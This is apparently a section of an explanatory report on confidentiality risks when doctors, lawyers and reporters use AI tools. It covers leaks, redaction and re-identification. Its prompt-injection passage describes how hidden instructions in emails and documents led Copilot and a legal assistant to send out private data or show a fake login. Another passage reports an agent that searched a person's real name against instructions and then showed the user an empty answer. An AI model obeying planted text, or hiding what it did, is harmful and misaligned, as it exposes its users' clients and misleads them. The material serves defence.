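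### Britain and the European Union

NHS England, which runs England's health service, issued guidance on AI note-takers in April 2025. It expects organisations to assess the data protection and clinical safety risks before using one. It also regards tools that summarise a conversation, rather than only transcribe it, as likely to be medical devices, which suppliers must register with the medicines regulator. In June 2025 it warned that clinicians were widely using tools that did not meet its standards, and that organisations using them risked data breaches and financial liability.

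British practices must tell patients about the tool, but they don't normally rely on consent as their legal basis under data protection law. The UK GDPR, like the EU's, generally prohibits processing health data but makes an exception for healthcare by professionals with a duty of secrecy. The written contract that the GDPR requires with a supplier works much like a business associate agreement. EU countries can add stricter rules. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime, and so is a doctor's unauthorised disclosure of a patient's secrets.

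Europe differs most from the US when patients type in their own symptoms. The GDPR applies to the AI provider whether the information comes from a hospital or a patient, so a patient in Lyon who describes a panic attack to ChatGPT keeps legal rights over that text, including the right to ask for its deletion. The GDPR also has no list of identifiers to remove. Information is still personal if someone could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A French doctor who sent an AI provider the edited note about the pharmacist's mother would therefore still be handling personal data, even if the provider could not identify the patient.

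## How has confidential material leaked through AI tools?

Most documented leaks through AI tools began with ordinary mistakes. Hospital staff pasted patient records into chatbots, users made web links to private chats, and a few companies left databases open to the internet. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can trick an assistant into revealing the contents of a mailbox, though there is no sign that anyone used the best-documented flaws of this kind to steal data. Separately, providers hand over chats when a court orders it.

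### Uploads to tools the employer had not approved

In spring 2023 Samsung let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, employees had pasted confidential material into it three times, including source code and the transcript of an internal meeting. There was no sign that anyone outside OpenAI saw the material, but Samsung could not retrieve it. In May the company banned generative AI tools on its devices.

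American hospitals are now reporting the same mistake with patients' records. At least five hospitals and care facilities disclosed such uploads in the second half of 2026:

| Organisation | What staff uploaded | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|
| Loma Linda University Health, California | A research file with record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic details | Asked the AI platform to delete it |
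| Weill Cornell Medicine, New York | Radiology data with record numbers, examination dates and clinical details, but no patient names | Suspended the research, asked for deletion and retrained staff |
| Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, Washington state | Case summaries with names, diagnoses and medication, affecting 12 patients | Wrote to the families and told the employee to delete the uploads |
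| Western State Hospital, Washington state | Information about four patients | Told the employee to delete the uploads |
| Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, Maryland | A spreadsheet covering 3,182 patients | Had the employee delete the chat, asked the AI company to delete its copy and offered credit monitoring |

The Johns Hopkins case is by far the largest of those with a published count, because a single spreadsheet held five months of admissions and treatment. Colon (2026), in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, traced the breach to an employee, not a hacker. The hospital found the upload during an internal review, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The spreadsheet listed names, treatment dates, departments and drugs, but no bank details or social security numbers. The credit monitoring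 that Diaz reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (2026) is therefore poorly suited to this breach, since it can warn patients that someone has opened a loan in their name, but not that someone has learned which drugs they take.

The data Weill Cornell's staff entered included medical record numbers and exact dates, which both count as identifiers under HIPAA, though staff may have thought it was safe because it contained no patient names. Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (2026) that staff entered the data between 10 and 20 June and that the institution first learned of it on 6 September. Loma Linda's upload on 25 May also happened during research. Loma Linda University Health (2026) says in its notice to patients that a review board had approved the study and that the upload was inadvertent.

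The Lake Burien employee used a personal ChatGPT account several times to draft case summaries, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of American reports. The two Washington facilities told staff to delete everything they had uploaded before closing their accounts.

Deleting the chat is sensible, but the provider may keep its own copy for a while. A hospital usually has no contract with the provider of an employee's personal account, so it cannot require proof that the copy has been deleted. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of what the employee disclosed, so the hospital should save a copy of the conversation first. Otherwise, it may not know which patients to notify.

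### Shared chats that search engines found

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users share a conversation as a web page. People mostly use this to show a chat to one person or a small group, but anyone with the link can open the page, and in 2025 and 2026 many of these pages appeared in Google searches.

ChatGPT used to let users make a shared chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. The magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 of these chats, according to The Washington Times (2025), and a later count reached almost 100,000. The chats did not directly identify the users, but several contained details that would help someone work out who they were (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Willison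 (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, took the episode as proof of how hard it is to design privacy settings, since these users had chosen the option without understanding it.

Three weeks later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Some contained medical and psychological questions.

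In July 2026, members of a Reddit forum discovered that a particular search phrase brought up many shared Claude conversations, some of which reportedly included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that a user who shares a chat is making it public. Nolan (2026) found in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that the search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages were still online for anyone who had the link. *Forbes* had reported the same problem with Claude a year earlier.

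Anthropic's answer is accurate but incomplete, because most people won't realize from a button marked "share" that they are publishing something. A search engine usually finds a page because its address appears somewhere public, so a link that a lawyer emails to a colleague is less likely to turn up in search results than one she posts in a forum. But she can't control where the colleague forwards it, so it would be safer for her to copy the text into a document on the firm's own system. She should also check her account for old links, because a page she shared last year may still be online.

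### Notetakers and transcription services

On 23 September 2024, doctors at a hospital in Ontario met online to discuss liver patients. Otter.ai, an AI transcription service that the hospital had not approved, joined the call without notice and recorded it. It then emailed the people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript, which is how the hospital found out. The transcript contained seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

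*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to a hospital, describes how the AI transcription tool Otter joined a hospital meeting through the account of a doctor who no longer worked there. The doctor had used his personal email address for the meeting, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left in June 2023. More than a year later, he installed Otter on his own device, where it could read his calendar, and it followed the link to the meeting.

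The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not reply to that request. The regulator said the hospital should have written to Otter itself, because the hospital was responsible for the patients' information, whoever held the account.

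The hospital then blocked Otter and DeepSeek's website on its network and rewrote its training, which had not mentioned AI when the doctor took it in 2021 and 2022. The block would not have prevented this leak, because the recording came through an outsider's account. Two of the regulator's recommendations probably would have prevented it: cancelling calendar invitations when people leave, and requiring the host of any meeting about patients to admit each participant by hand.

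In November 2021, Phelim Kine, a reporter at *Politico*, interviewed Mustafa Aksu, a Uyghur human rights advocate, about psychological trauma among Uyghurs abroad. They spoke over Signal, an encrypted phone app, and Kine recorded the conversation with Otter. The next day Otter sent him a message asking about the purpose of the recording "titled 'Mustafa Aksu'". Kine (2022) writes in *My journey down the rabbit hole of every journalist’s favorite app* that he wondered whether the message was a phishing attack or a sign that somebody was spying on him.

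Schneier (2022), in *Possible Government Surveillance of the Otter.ai Transcription App*, wrote that it was hard to tell whether the case was customer service or Chinese surveillance. Nobody showed that the recording had leaked. But encryption had protected the call only between the two phones, and the recording then went to a company whose systems held the interviewee's name. Reporters can at least keep sources' names out of file titles.

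### Faults at the provider and its suppliers

Users can also lose control of confidential text without making a mistake. On 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source software that ChatGPT relied on let some people see the titles of other users' chats. ChatGPT writes these titles from what the user typed, so a title alone could reveal that a lawyer was working on a particular company's bankruptcy. OpenAI found that the bug may also have exposed the first message of some new chats and the payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug.

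In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Wiz took only minutes to find the database, so someone malicious could have found it first.

Smaller companies have made similar errors. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that 302.ai, a platform that gives customers access to many AI models, had exposed private chats and business documents. In December 2025, *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* described how a researcher got into files that the law firm Margolis kept with Filevine, which sells AI software to lawyers. According to the researcher, an attacker could have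 copied every file the firm's lawyers used, including medical records and documents under court protection. The researcher searched for "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results, stopped and told Filevine, which fixed the fault. Lawyers put that word at the bottom of routine emails, so the number is a poor measure of how many real secrets were there. A firm that had read only the contract between Filevine and its AI supplier would not have learned of this risk.

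Some faults let an AI tool process confidential text against an organisation's settings without showing it to outsiders. Microsoft lets organisations label emails as confidential and set a rule to stop Copilot, its AI assistant for Office, from processing them. On 21 January 2026 customers reported that Copilot was summarising these emails anyway. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, acknowledged the problem in a notice on 3 February, and was distributing a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) remarks that the Sent Items folder would seem easy to test before release. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that those folders presumably contain whole threads, including emails from other people. According to Briefly's *Copilot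 Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a support site for Britain's National Health Service reposted Microsoft's notice, though this doesn't show that the fault affected any patient's information.

Copilot was probably showing most people emails they had written themselves, so the practical harm may have been small. The fault matters more to a firm that has promised a client to keep a case away from AI. Such a firm could have labeled every email correctly and still have broken that promise for weeks.

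Data can also leak through an AI provider's suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for API customers. The data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect phishing, in which a criminal sends a message while posing as someone the victim trusts. A newsroom whose staff appeared in the data would have lost no documents, but the attacker would know which of them to target with messages about their OpenAI accounts.

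Many thefts from lawyers have nothing to do with AI. An intruder had access to part of DocketWise, a case management service for American immigration lawyers, from September 2025 until the following spring, when the company disclosed a breach affecting 116,666 people. Some lawyers kept asylum applications and deportation defence files there, according to ComplexDiscovery. Bressler's *Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (2026) describes how attackers phoned lawyers in November 2026, posed as their IT departments, and stole client files from four of Canada's top law firms.

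### Instructions hidden in emails and documents

An AI model receives the user's request and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore instructions inside documents, but this training doesn't always work. An attacker can therefore write an instruction into an email, a web page or a PDF, perhaps in white type that a human reader won't notice, and hope the assistant follows it. This is called prompt injection.

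An attack on a chatbot that only summarises what the user pastes in usually just produces a bad summary. The danger comes from connecting the assistant to other systems. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, names three ingredients that together allow theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some way of sending data out. An assistant connected to a mailbox has the first two, because it can read private email and anyone can send it a message. If it can also send replies or load web addresses, it has the third.

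All three professions are exposed to this because they have to read text from people they don't trust. Reporters publish an address for tips so that strangers will write to them. Defence lawyers receive documents from the prosecution and emails from witnesses, and doctors receive referral letters and patients' messages.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that the security company Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private material just by sending an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it searched her emails and files for relevant text and could retrieve the attacker's email along with private material. The instructions were for Copilot to put some of that material into a web address on the attacker's server. Her browser then requested the address while displaying the answer, which sent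 the private text to the server.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could have let an attacker obtain sensitive data by sending a user an email, even if the user never opened it or clicked on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data this way (Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*).

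SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2026, could expose company data after one click. The security company Varonis found that a link on a genuine Microsoft address could carry a search request, which Copilot ran as though the employee had typed it. The search could reach the employee's emails, calendar and company files, and two further weaknesses let an attacker receive the results. The Next Web points out that checking the link would not have warned staff, because it led to microsoft.com. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers at the beginning of June, before Varonis published it on the 15th, and there was no evidence of real attacks (Let's Data Science's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*).

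Paubox's *Hidden prompt attack in legal AI tool exposes risk to law firms* describes a related flaw that researchers found in Vincent, the AI assistant in the legal research service vLex. Text hidden in a legal document could make Vincent display a fake login window over the real one, and the attacker would get any password the lawyer typed there. Someone on the other side of a case would be the obvious person to plant such a document, because they already have a legitimate reason to send the lawyer files.

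Criminals are trying this outside laboratories. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). This finding doesn't show how often such attempts work.

One public experiment suggests that crude attempts to extract secrets from an AI assistant now mostly fail. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to extract them. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They impersonated administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but none succeeded. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), Irarrázaval writes that the experiment left him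 less worried about prompt injection, though he expects weaker models to do worse.

The test was easier for the assistant than real use in some respects. The assistant had orders never to reveal that particular file, and after about 500 emails it noted that it was probably in a security exercise. An AI assistant working for a lawyer would face one well-written malicious message among a hundred honest ones, and it has to quote from her files all day, so its instructions can't forbid it to reveal them. The test also can't rule out a low success rate. Even if all 6,000 attempts had been equally good, their failure would be compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000, which would be excellent for one inbox but poor for a company with millions of customers.

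Removing one of Willison's three ingredients can reduce the risk more reliably. If the defence lawyer uses an assistant that can read the case file but can't open web addresses or send email, a hidden instruction in a prosecution document may spoil his timeline, but it can't easily make the assistant send the client's account to anyone.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Hospitals dominate the list of recent leaks partly because the law requires them to report breaches. HIPAA generally requires an American hospital to tell patients about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, and Ontario has its own reporting rules. State breach laws also apply to law firms, but they mostly cover data such as Social Security numbers and bank details. They often wouldn't cover a client's description of the night of a crime, so the firm might have to tell only the client. A reporter who has exposed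 a source has no general duty to announce it, and has a good reason not to, since doing so could help investigators find the source.

Which leaks come to light also depends on chance. The Ontario hospital learned about its recording because Otter emailed the transcript to the participants. If an employee photographs a chart with his own phone and uploads it to his own account, there is no record on the hospital's network. Given how common unapproved AI tools were in Wolters Kluwer's hospital survey, a handful of notices a year probably doesn't cover most of the uploads.

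The published numbers can't be added together because some count search results and others count files or patients. A single exposed file may also name nobody or thousands of people. The leak involving seven Ontario patients may well have been worse for the people in it than the leak of 370,000 Grok chats.

Few of the published accounts identify a source who lost a job or a client who lost a case because of a leak through an AI tool. Most of these uploads probably did no harm, since providers store billions of items and nobody may ever open a given spreadsheet. But harm of this kind is also hard to trace. An official fired for talking to the press is unlikely to learn that the investigation began with a chat page somebody found on Google. Weill Cornell said it had seen no sign that anyone misused its patients' data, but a hospital cannot check the AI company's servers for misuse.

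## Can the secret be kept off the provider's servers?

A professional can keep a secret off the provider's servers by running a model on her own computer, or by removing the secret from the text before she sends it. A good laptop can now transcribe and summarise a recording without an internet connection, although the best downloadable models are far too big to run on a laptop. Removing secrets works fairly well for phone numbers but badly for facts that only a few people know.

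### How much memory a model needs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A model that runs on the user's own device or office server is called a local model, and no provider receives its prompts. The developer's country then matters much less for confidentiality. DeepSeek's website sends prompts to a Chinese company, but a downloaded DeepSeek model is a file of numbers that does not send prompts anywhere by itself.

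Those numbers are the model's parameters, and a computer has to hold them in fast memory while the model works. The space they take is easy to calculate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 gigabytes. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter, which would take 140 gigabytes for the same model. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, called quantisation, slightly reduces accuracy.

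The computer also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the software stores 163,840 two-byte numbers for each token (a word or part of one), or about a third of a megabyte. The transcript of an hour-long interview runs to roughly 12,000 tokens, so it adds about 4 gigabytes to the 35.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits, before working memory | What can run it |
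|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 2 GB | Most recent laptops |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation with 48 GB or more of fast memory |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | An office server with at least six 96 GB graphics cards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | At least sixteen such cards |

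*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word (55 billion of 1.1 trillion in Ergo's case). This makes them faster, but the computer still has to store the rest. A large law firm could buy a server for Ergo, but a firm that rents one from a cloud company is again trusting an outsider with its text.

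### How far behind are downloadable models?

The largest open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

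Public tests may overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model to questions that anyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Models small enough to run on a laptop lag further behind the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests.

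*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. Averaged across four kinds of document, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro 83 and Qwen3.8 27B 78. Kimi has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the Qwen model but scored only five points higher. On this task, a lawyer would gain more accuracy by moving from Kimi to Fable than by moving from Qwen on a laptop to Kimi on a server full of graphics cards.

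### Transcribing, summarising and searching

Transcription is the easiest of these jobs to do locally. The largest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released for download in 2022, has about 1.5 billion parameters and takes up about 3 gigabytes even at 16 bits per parameter. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of the clips they tested. They used OpenAI's hosted copy, so the finding is not a reason to prefer a cloud service. Because the mistakes look like real speech, a reporter should check every quotation against the recording.

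The closest evidence on summarising is a test of rewriting interview transcripts. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) had models disguise the speaker while keeping what the interview was about. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough to run on the same laptop, preserved 76 per cent of the information they checked for, against 72 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using the same method. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer closed models would probably do better. The test ran Qwen on a hosting company's servers, at a numerical precision that a laptop might not match.

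Searching a pile of documents needs a second, smaller model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the computer can find passages close in meaning to a question. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model of this kind, with 8 billion parameters, to match prompts with descriptions of people. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it would take 4 gigabytes. The paper did not compare it with a cloud service, so a lawyer who depends on finding every mention of a witness should also run an ordinary word search.

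The defence lawyer's six pages are an easy case because they come to perhaps 4,000 tokens, and he can read them himself to check the timeline that a 27-billion-parameter model produces. He would have more reason to want a stronger model for 10,000 pages of police files, because he couldn't check everything.

### What a local model leaves exposed

A local model keeps the secret on the user's machine, where the files still need protecting. Many apps for running local models save the conversation, and the computer may automatically copy that history to an online backup. Investigators who seize the device, as FBI agents seized a *Washington Post* reporter's, may get the document, the summary and the chat. An opponent in a lawsuit can also demand a saved chat from the person who holds it.

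Deleting the visible history may not remove every copy of a prompt. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined consumer software for running local models, using 12 separate users, and recovered prompt text from 11 of them, in 110 readable copies. Changing the software to wipe some of the copies removed 69 per cent of the recoverable text by volume, but still left recoverable text from 11 users, because the software had kept the prompts in several forms. A newsroom that puts one shared model in the office should therefore assume that whoever controls that machine can read everyone's prompts.

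Web search is a less obvious leak, because a local model writes its own queries and sends them to a search company. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) told a model not to identify the person in an interview. It sent eight searches, two of which contained the person's real name, and then returned an empty answer, which is all the user would have seen. Some apps also list local models in the same menu as bigger ones that run on the app company's servers. The simplest check is to turn off the wifi and see whether the assistant still answers.

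### Taking the names out

If the local model isn't good enough, the professional can remove sensitive details from the text and send the rest to a stronger one. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares two ways that redaction tools find these details. Pattern matching looks for fixed formats such as email addresses and phone numbers. It is fast and predictable but cannot recognise unfamiliar names. Name recognition uses a trained model to predict which words are people, places or organisations. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines both methods.

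Detection software can find nearly all formatted details. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), the best detector caught 99.9 per cent of email addresses and 98.6 per cent of card numbers while rarely flagging harmless text. Other details are harder to detect. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), two standard tools caught 76 and 80 per cent of the identifiers in clinical notes. Large language models reached 98 per cent, but one of them also flagged more than 2,000 harmless passages. *REDACT* (2026) measured the most sensitive details separately and found that Presidio caught 7 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77 per cent.

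A tool that catches most identifiers can still miss at least one in most documents. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) treats catching about 95 per cent of direct identifiers as the practical standard for clinical text. At that rate, a note with 20 identifiers has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of having them all caught, assuming each miss is independent.

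A redaction tool built for one kind of document can do well even when a single miss counts as failure. California requires prosecutors to decide on charges from reports without names or mentions of race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, their own tool for this job, on real police reports. It left a name or another item the law covers in only 3.3 per cent of them, and did better than leading open-source tools. Correcting errors found during testing had cut its failure rate by nearly 80 per cent.

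bc2 works for hiding a suspect's race from a prosecutor, but it sends the full report to Microsoft's document service and to GPT-4.1, so a defence lawyer can't use it to keep a client's identity from a provider. Most of the language models with the best scores on clinical notes and in *REDACT* are also used over the internet. Anyone who wants to keep the text on their own computers has to choose among the weaker tools or run a large open-weight model to redact it.

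It is also unclear what a perfect redaction would be. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) marked up 200 documents by hand, separating details that are always sensitive from those that depend on the context. A sales figure, for example, may be harmless unless the memo is marked internal. When 85 people redacted some of the documents, they agreed with 89 per cent of the always-sensitive markings and 48 per cent of the context-dependent ones. The best models scored 0.71 out of 1 across the benchmark, and Privacy Filter, a redaction model that OpenAI released in 2026, scored 0.58.

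### Substitute names and a local cleaner

Replacing each person's name with a fixed substitute is better than blacking out every name, which makes a document hard to follow. The client becomes [Person 1] and his business partner [Person 2] on every page. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a method in which the user's computer keeps a private table of who is who, sends only the edited text, and puts the real names back into the answer. The assistant can still work out, for example, that [Person 2] arrived before [Person 1]. When several documents belong to one case, the table has to cover all of them, or the same person may be [Person 2] in one and [Person 5] in the next. Because the table reveals every replaced name, it needs at least as much protection as the original text.

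Invented details are riskier than labels. Liu and colleagues compared deleting private details with replacing them with made-up ones, using another AI model to score the answers. For tasks that depended on facts, false health information did far more damage than leaving the detail out, because the assistant relied on it. Made-up details did better when the user mainly wanted sympathy or wanted to see how a financial calculation works. The lawyer can safely replace names with labels, but a made-up date could create a false contradiction in his timeline.

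Some details can be removed from a prompt without making the answer worse. In the same study, removing health details from prompts that asked the AI to carry out a task slightly improved the answers on average, while removing information about the people involved made them much worse.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small local model to do the cleaning. It picks out the private statements, decides whether to keep, delete or replace each one, and restores the details when the answer comes back. It has 4 billion parameters and fits on almost any laptop. It found 73 per cent of the private statements, up from 52 per cent before training. In its strictest mode, 40.5 per cent of the private statements in 200 test prompts still reached the remote model. In the mode that favours good answers, the results matched or beat those from the unedited prompt 87 per cent of the time, but this mode deliberately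 leaves in most of the private statements it finds. Even the strict mode leaks too much to support a promise of secrecy unless someone reads the text before it is sent.

Cleaned text can also reveal what the user is doing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, removed the names and figures from 100 tasks, and the cloud model still guessed the task correctly 93 to 99 per cent of the time. A request to share out scarce medical supplies among hospitals suggests a health emergency even with the hospitals' names removed. In their solution, a local model disguises the problem by turning the supplies into computer chips and the hospitals into computing jobs. It sends that puzzle to the cloud and translates the solution back. Correct guesses fell to nearly zero. This suits problems with a mathematical core, but it can't produce a useful timeline from a client's account of a night.

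### Naming people from "anonymous" text

Language models are good at identifying the person a text is about, even after the names have been removed. The earliest demonstrations used 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had published without identifying details. According to Wen and Li, Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists who had mentioned specific projects in one study, and Simon Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 in another. These interviewees were easier to identify than most. When Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

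Nobody could check those matches against the participants' real identities, so Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, and generated an interview with each from the public facts. With web search, the best models named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Answers that the strongest models marked as confident were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so an investigator could ignore the other answers.

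They then tried defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved:

| What they did to the text | Average success of the models |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75% |
| Masked names and places with Presidio | 62% |
| Masked and then paraphrased | 46% |
| Cut the passages that a trained 7-billion-parameter model marked as risky | 35% |
| Replaced true details with false ones | 34% |

After Presidio masked these interviews, at least one model could still name the person in 85 per cent of them. Presidio changed only 0.4 per cent of the characters because it works from a list of categories, similar to HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers. A job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone even if none of them is on the list. Using false details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and attributed them to transcription errors.

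These people were easier to find than most because each had a public web page. A nurse with no online presence would be much safer from a stranger with a search engine. But three downloadable models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people without any search, using only what they had learned in training. An investigator can run these models on a private machine, where no provider can refuse the request.

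More thorough rewriting protects speakers better but loses more information. Li and colleagues worked with 53 of the real Anthropic interviews they had already traced to their speakers. After Presidio processed the interviews, models with web search could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. After a process that found the details that gave each speaker away and then rewrote them, models could identify 0 to 7. Presidio kept 96 per cent of the information, and the rewriting kept 72 to 76 per cent. Asking a model once to anonymise the text left 11 to 33 speakers identifiable, and a longer, more careful instruction did worse than a short one. The best process began by letting a model search the web with the original interview, so a lawyer who followed that process exactly would expose the client in the first step.

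Writing style can also give away an author. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of suspects. It named the writer of 55 per cent of some 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It also found the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, rising to 69 per cent for people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year. It did worse on short texts, and almost never named a person whose writing it was unlikely to have seen. On a smaller set of private reviews, the accuracy of two other models fell from about 41 per cent to 15 per cent when the reviews were first rewritten by a model to disguise their style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also found that guided rewriting made it harder to identify who wrote news articles.

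A source who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this kind of guess, but an academic adviser or a keen blogger is not. Guessing is also easier with a short list of suspects, which leak investigations usually start with. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared how well human researchers and language models could pick a paper's author from a few plausible candidates. The researchers were right 11 per cent of the time and the models 42 per cent. The same techniques would work on the 20 million chats that OpenAI handed over in the *New York Times* case after removing personal details, though the court's protective order limits who may try them.

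### The leaked memo, both ways

The reporter has a memo that went to a dozen people and has interviewed one of them for an hour. Suppose the memo says a department will leave some water test results out of its annual summary. In the interview, the source explains why: "On the Tuesday call, Martin Hale said the Ferris Lake numbers would only cause panic." Five people were on that call, and all had received the memo.

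If she runs the transcript through a redaction tool, it takes out the official's name, the lake and perhaps the day. The sentence becomes "On the [DATE] call, [PERSON] said the [PLACE] numbers would only cause panic." The source's name was never in it. A contract reviewer at the AI company would learn almost nothing from this, but an investigator who got the chat with a warrant would know which department it was and could look up who had joined the call.

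| What the redacted text still contains | People who could be the source |
|---|---|
| The contents of the memo | 12 |
| What someone said on the call | 5 |
| "I'd only been there a few months" | Perhaps 1 |

Anyone with the staff list could do this without a language model. To protect the source, the reporter has to check how many people could have known each fact in the transcript. She can change the sentence to "An official thought the results would worry the public", which any of the twelve might have heard, and cut the remark about the new job. The assistant can then help organise the story, and she can add the details back from her own notes. But she needs a transcript first, and because the recording contains the source's voice, it has to be transcribed locally.

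The local method relies less on her judgement. On a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and the wifi off, Whisper transcribes the interview and Qwen3.8 27B summarises the transcript and the memo. The summary will be worse than Fable's, but that matters little because she will listen to the one-hour interview again anyway. No provider has a log to hand over. The laptop now holds the recording, the memo, the transcript and the app's history, so she needs to encrypt its disk, keep these files out of automatic backups, and delete them on the newsroom's schedule.

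Neither method protects the source if the published story quotes the call. The department already knows which five people were on it.

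## How can a provider run a model on text it cannot read?

A provider can run its model inside a part of a server that its own staff cannot look into. The user's device can check this before sending any text. Apple, Google and Meta use this technique, called confidential computing, for some AI features on phones. By December 2026 a law firm could also buy it from a few smaller companies. OpenAI was testing a version with a small group of customers, and Anthropic had published a design but had not released a product.

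Confidential computing is meant to protect a prompt while the model processes it, when ordinary encryption no longer does, as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026).

### The protected part of the server

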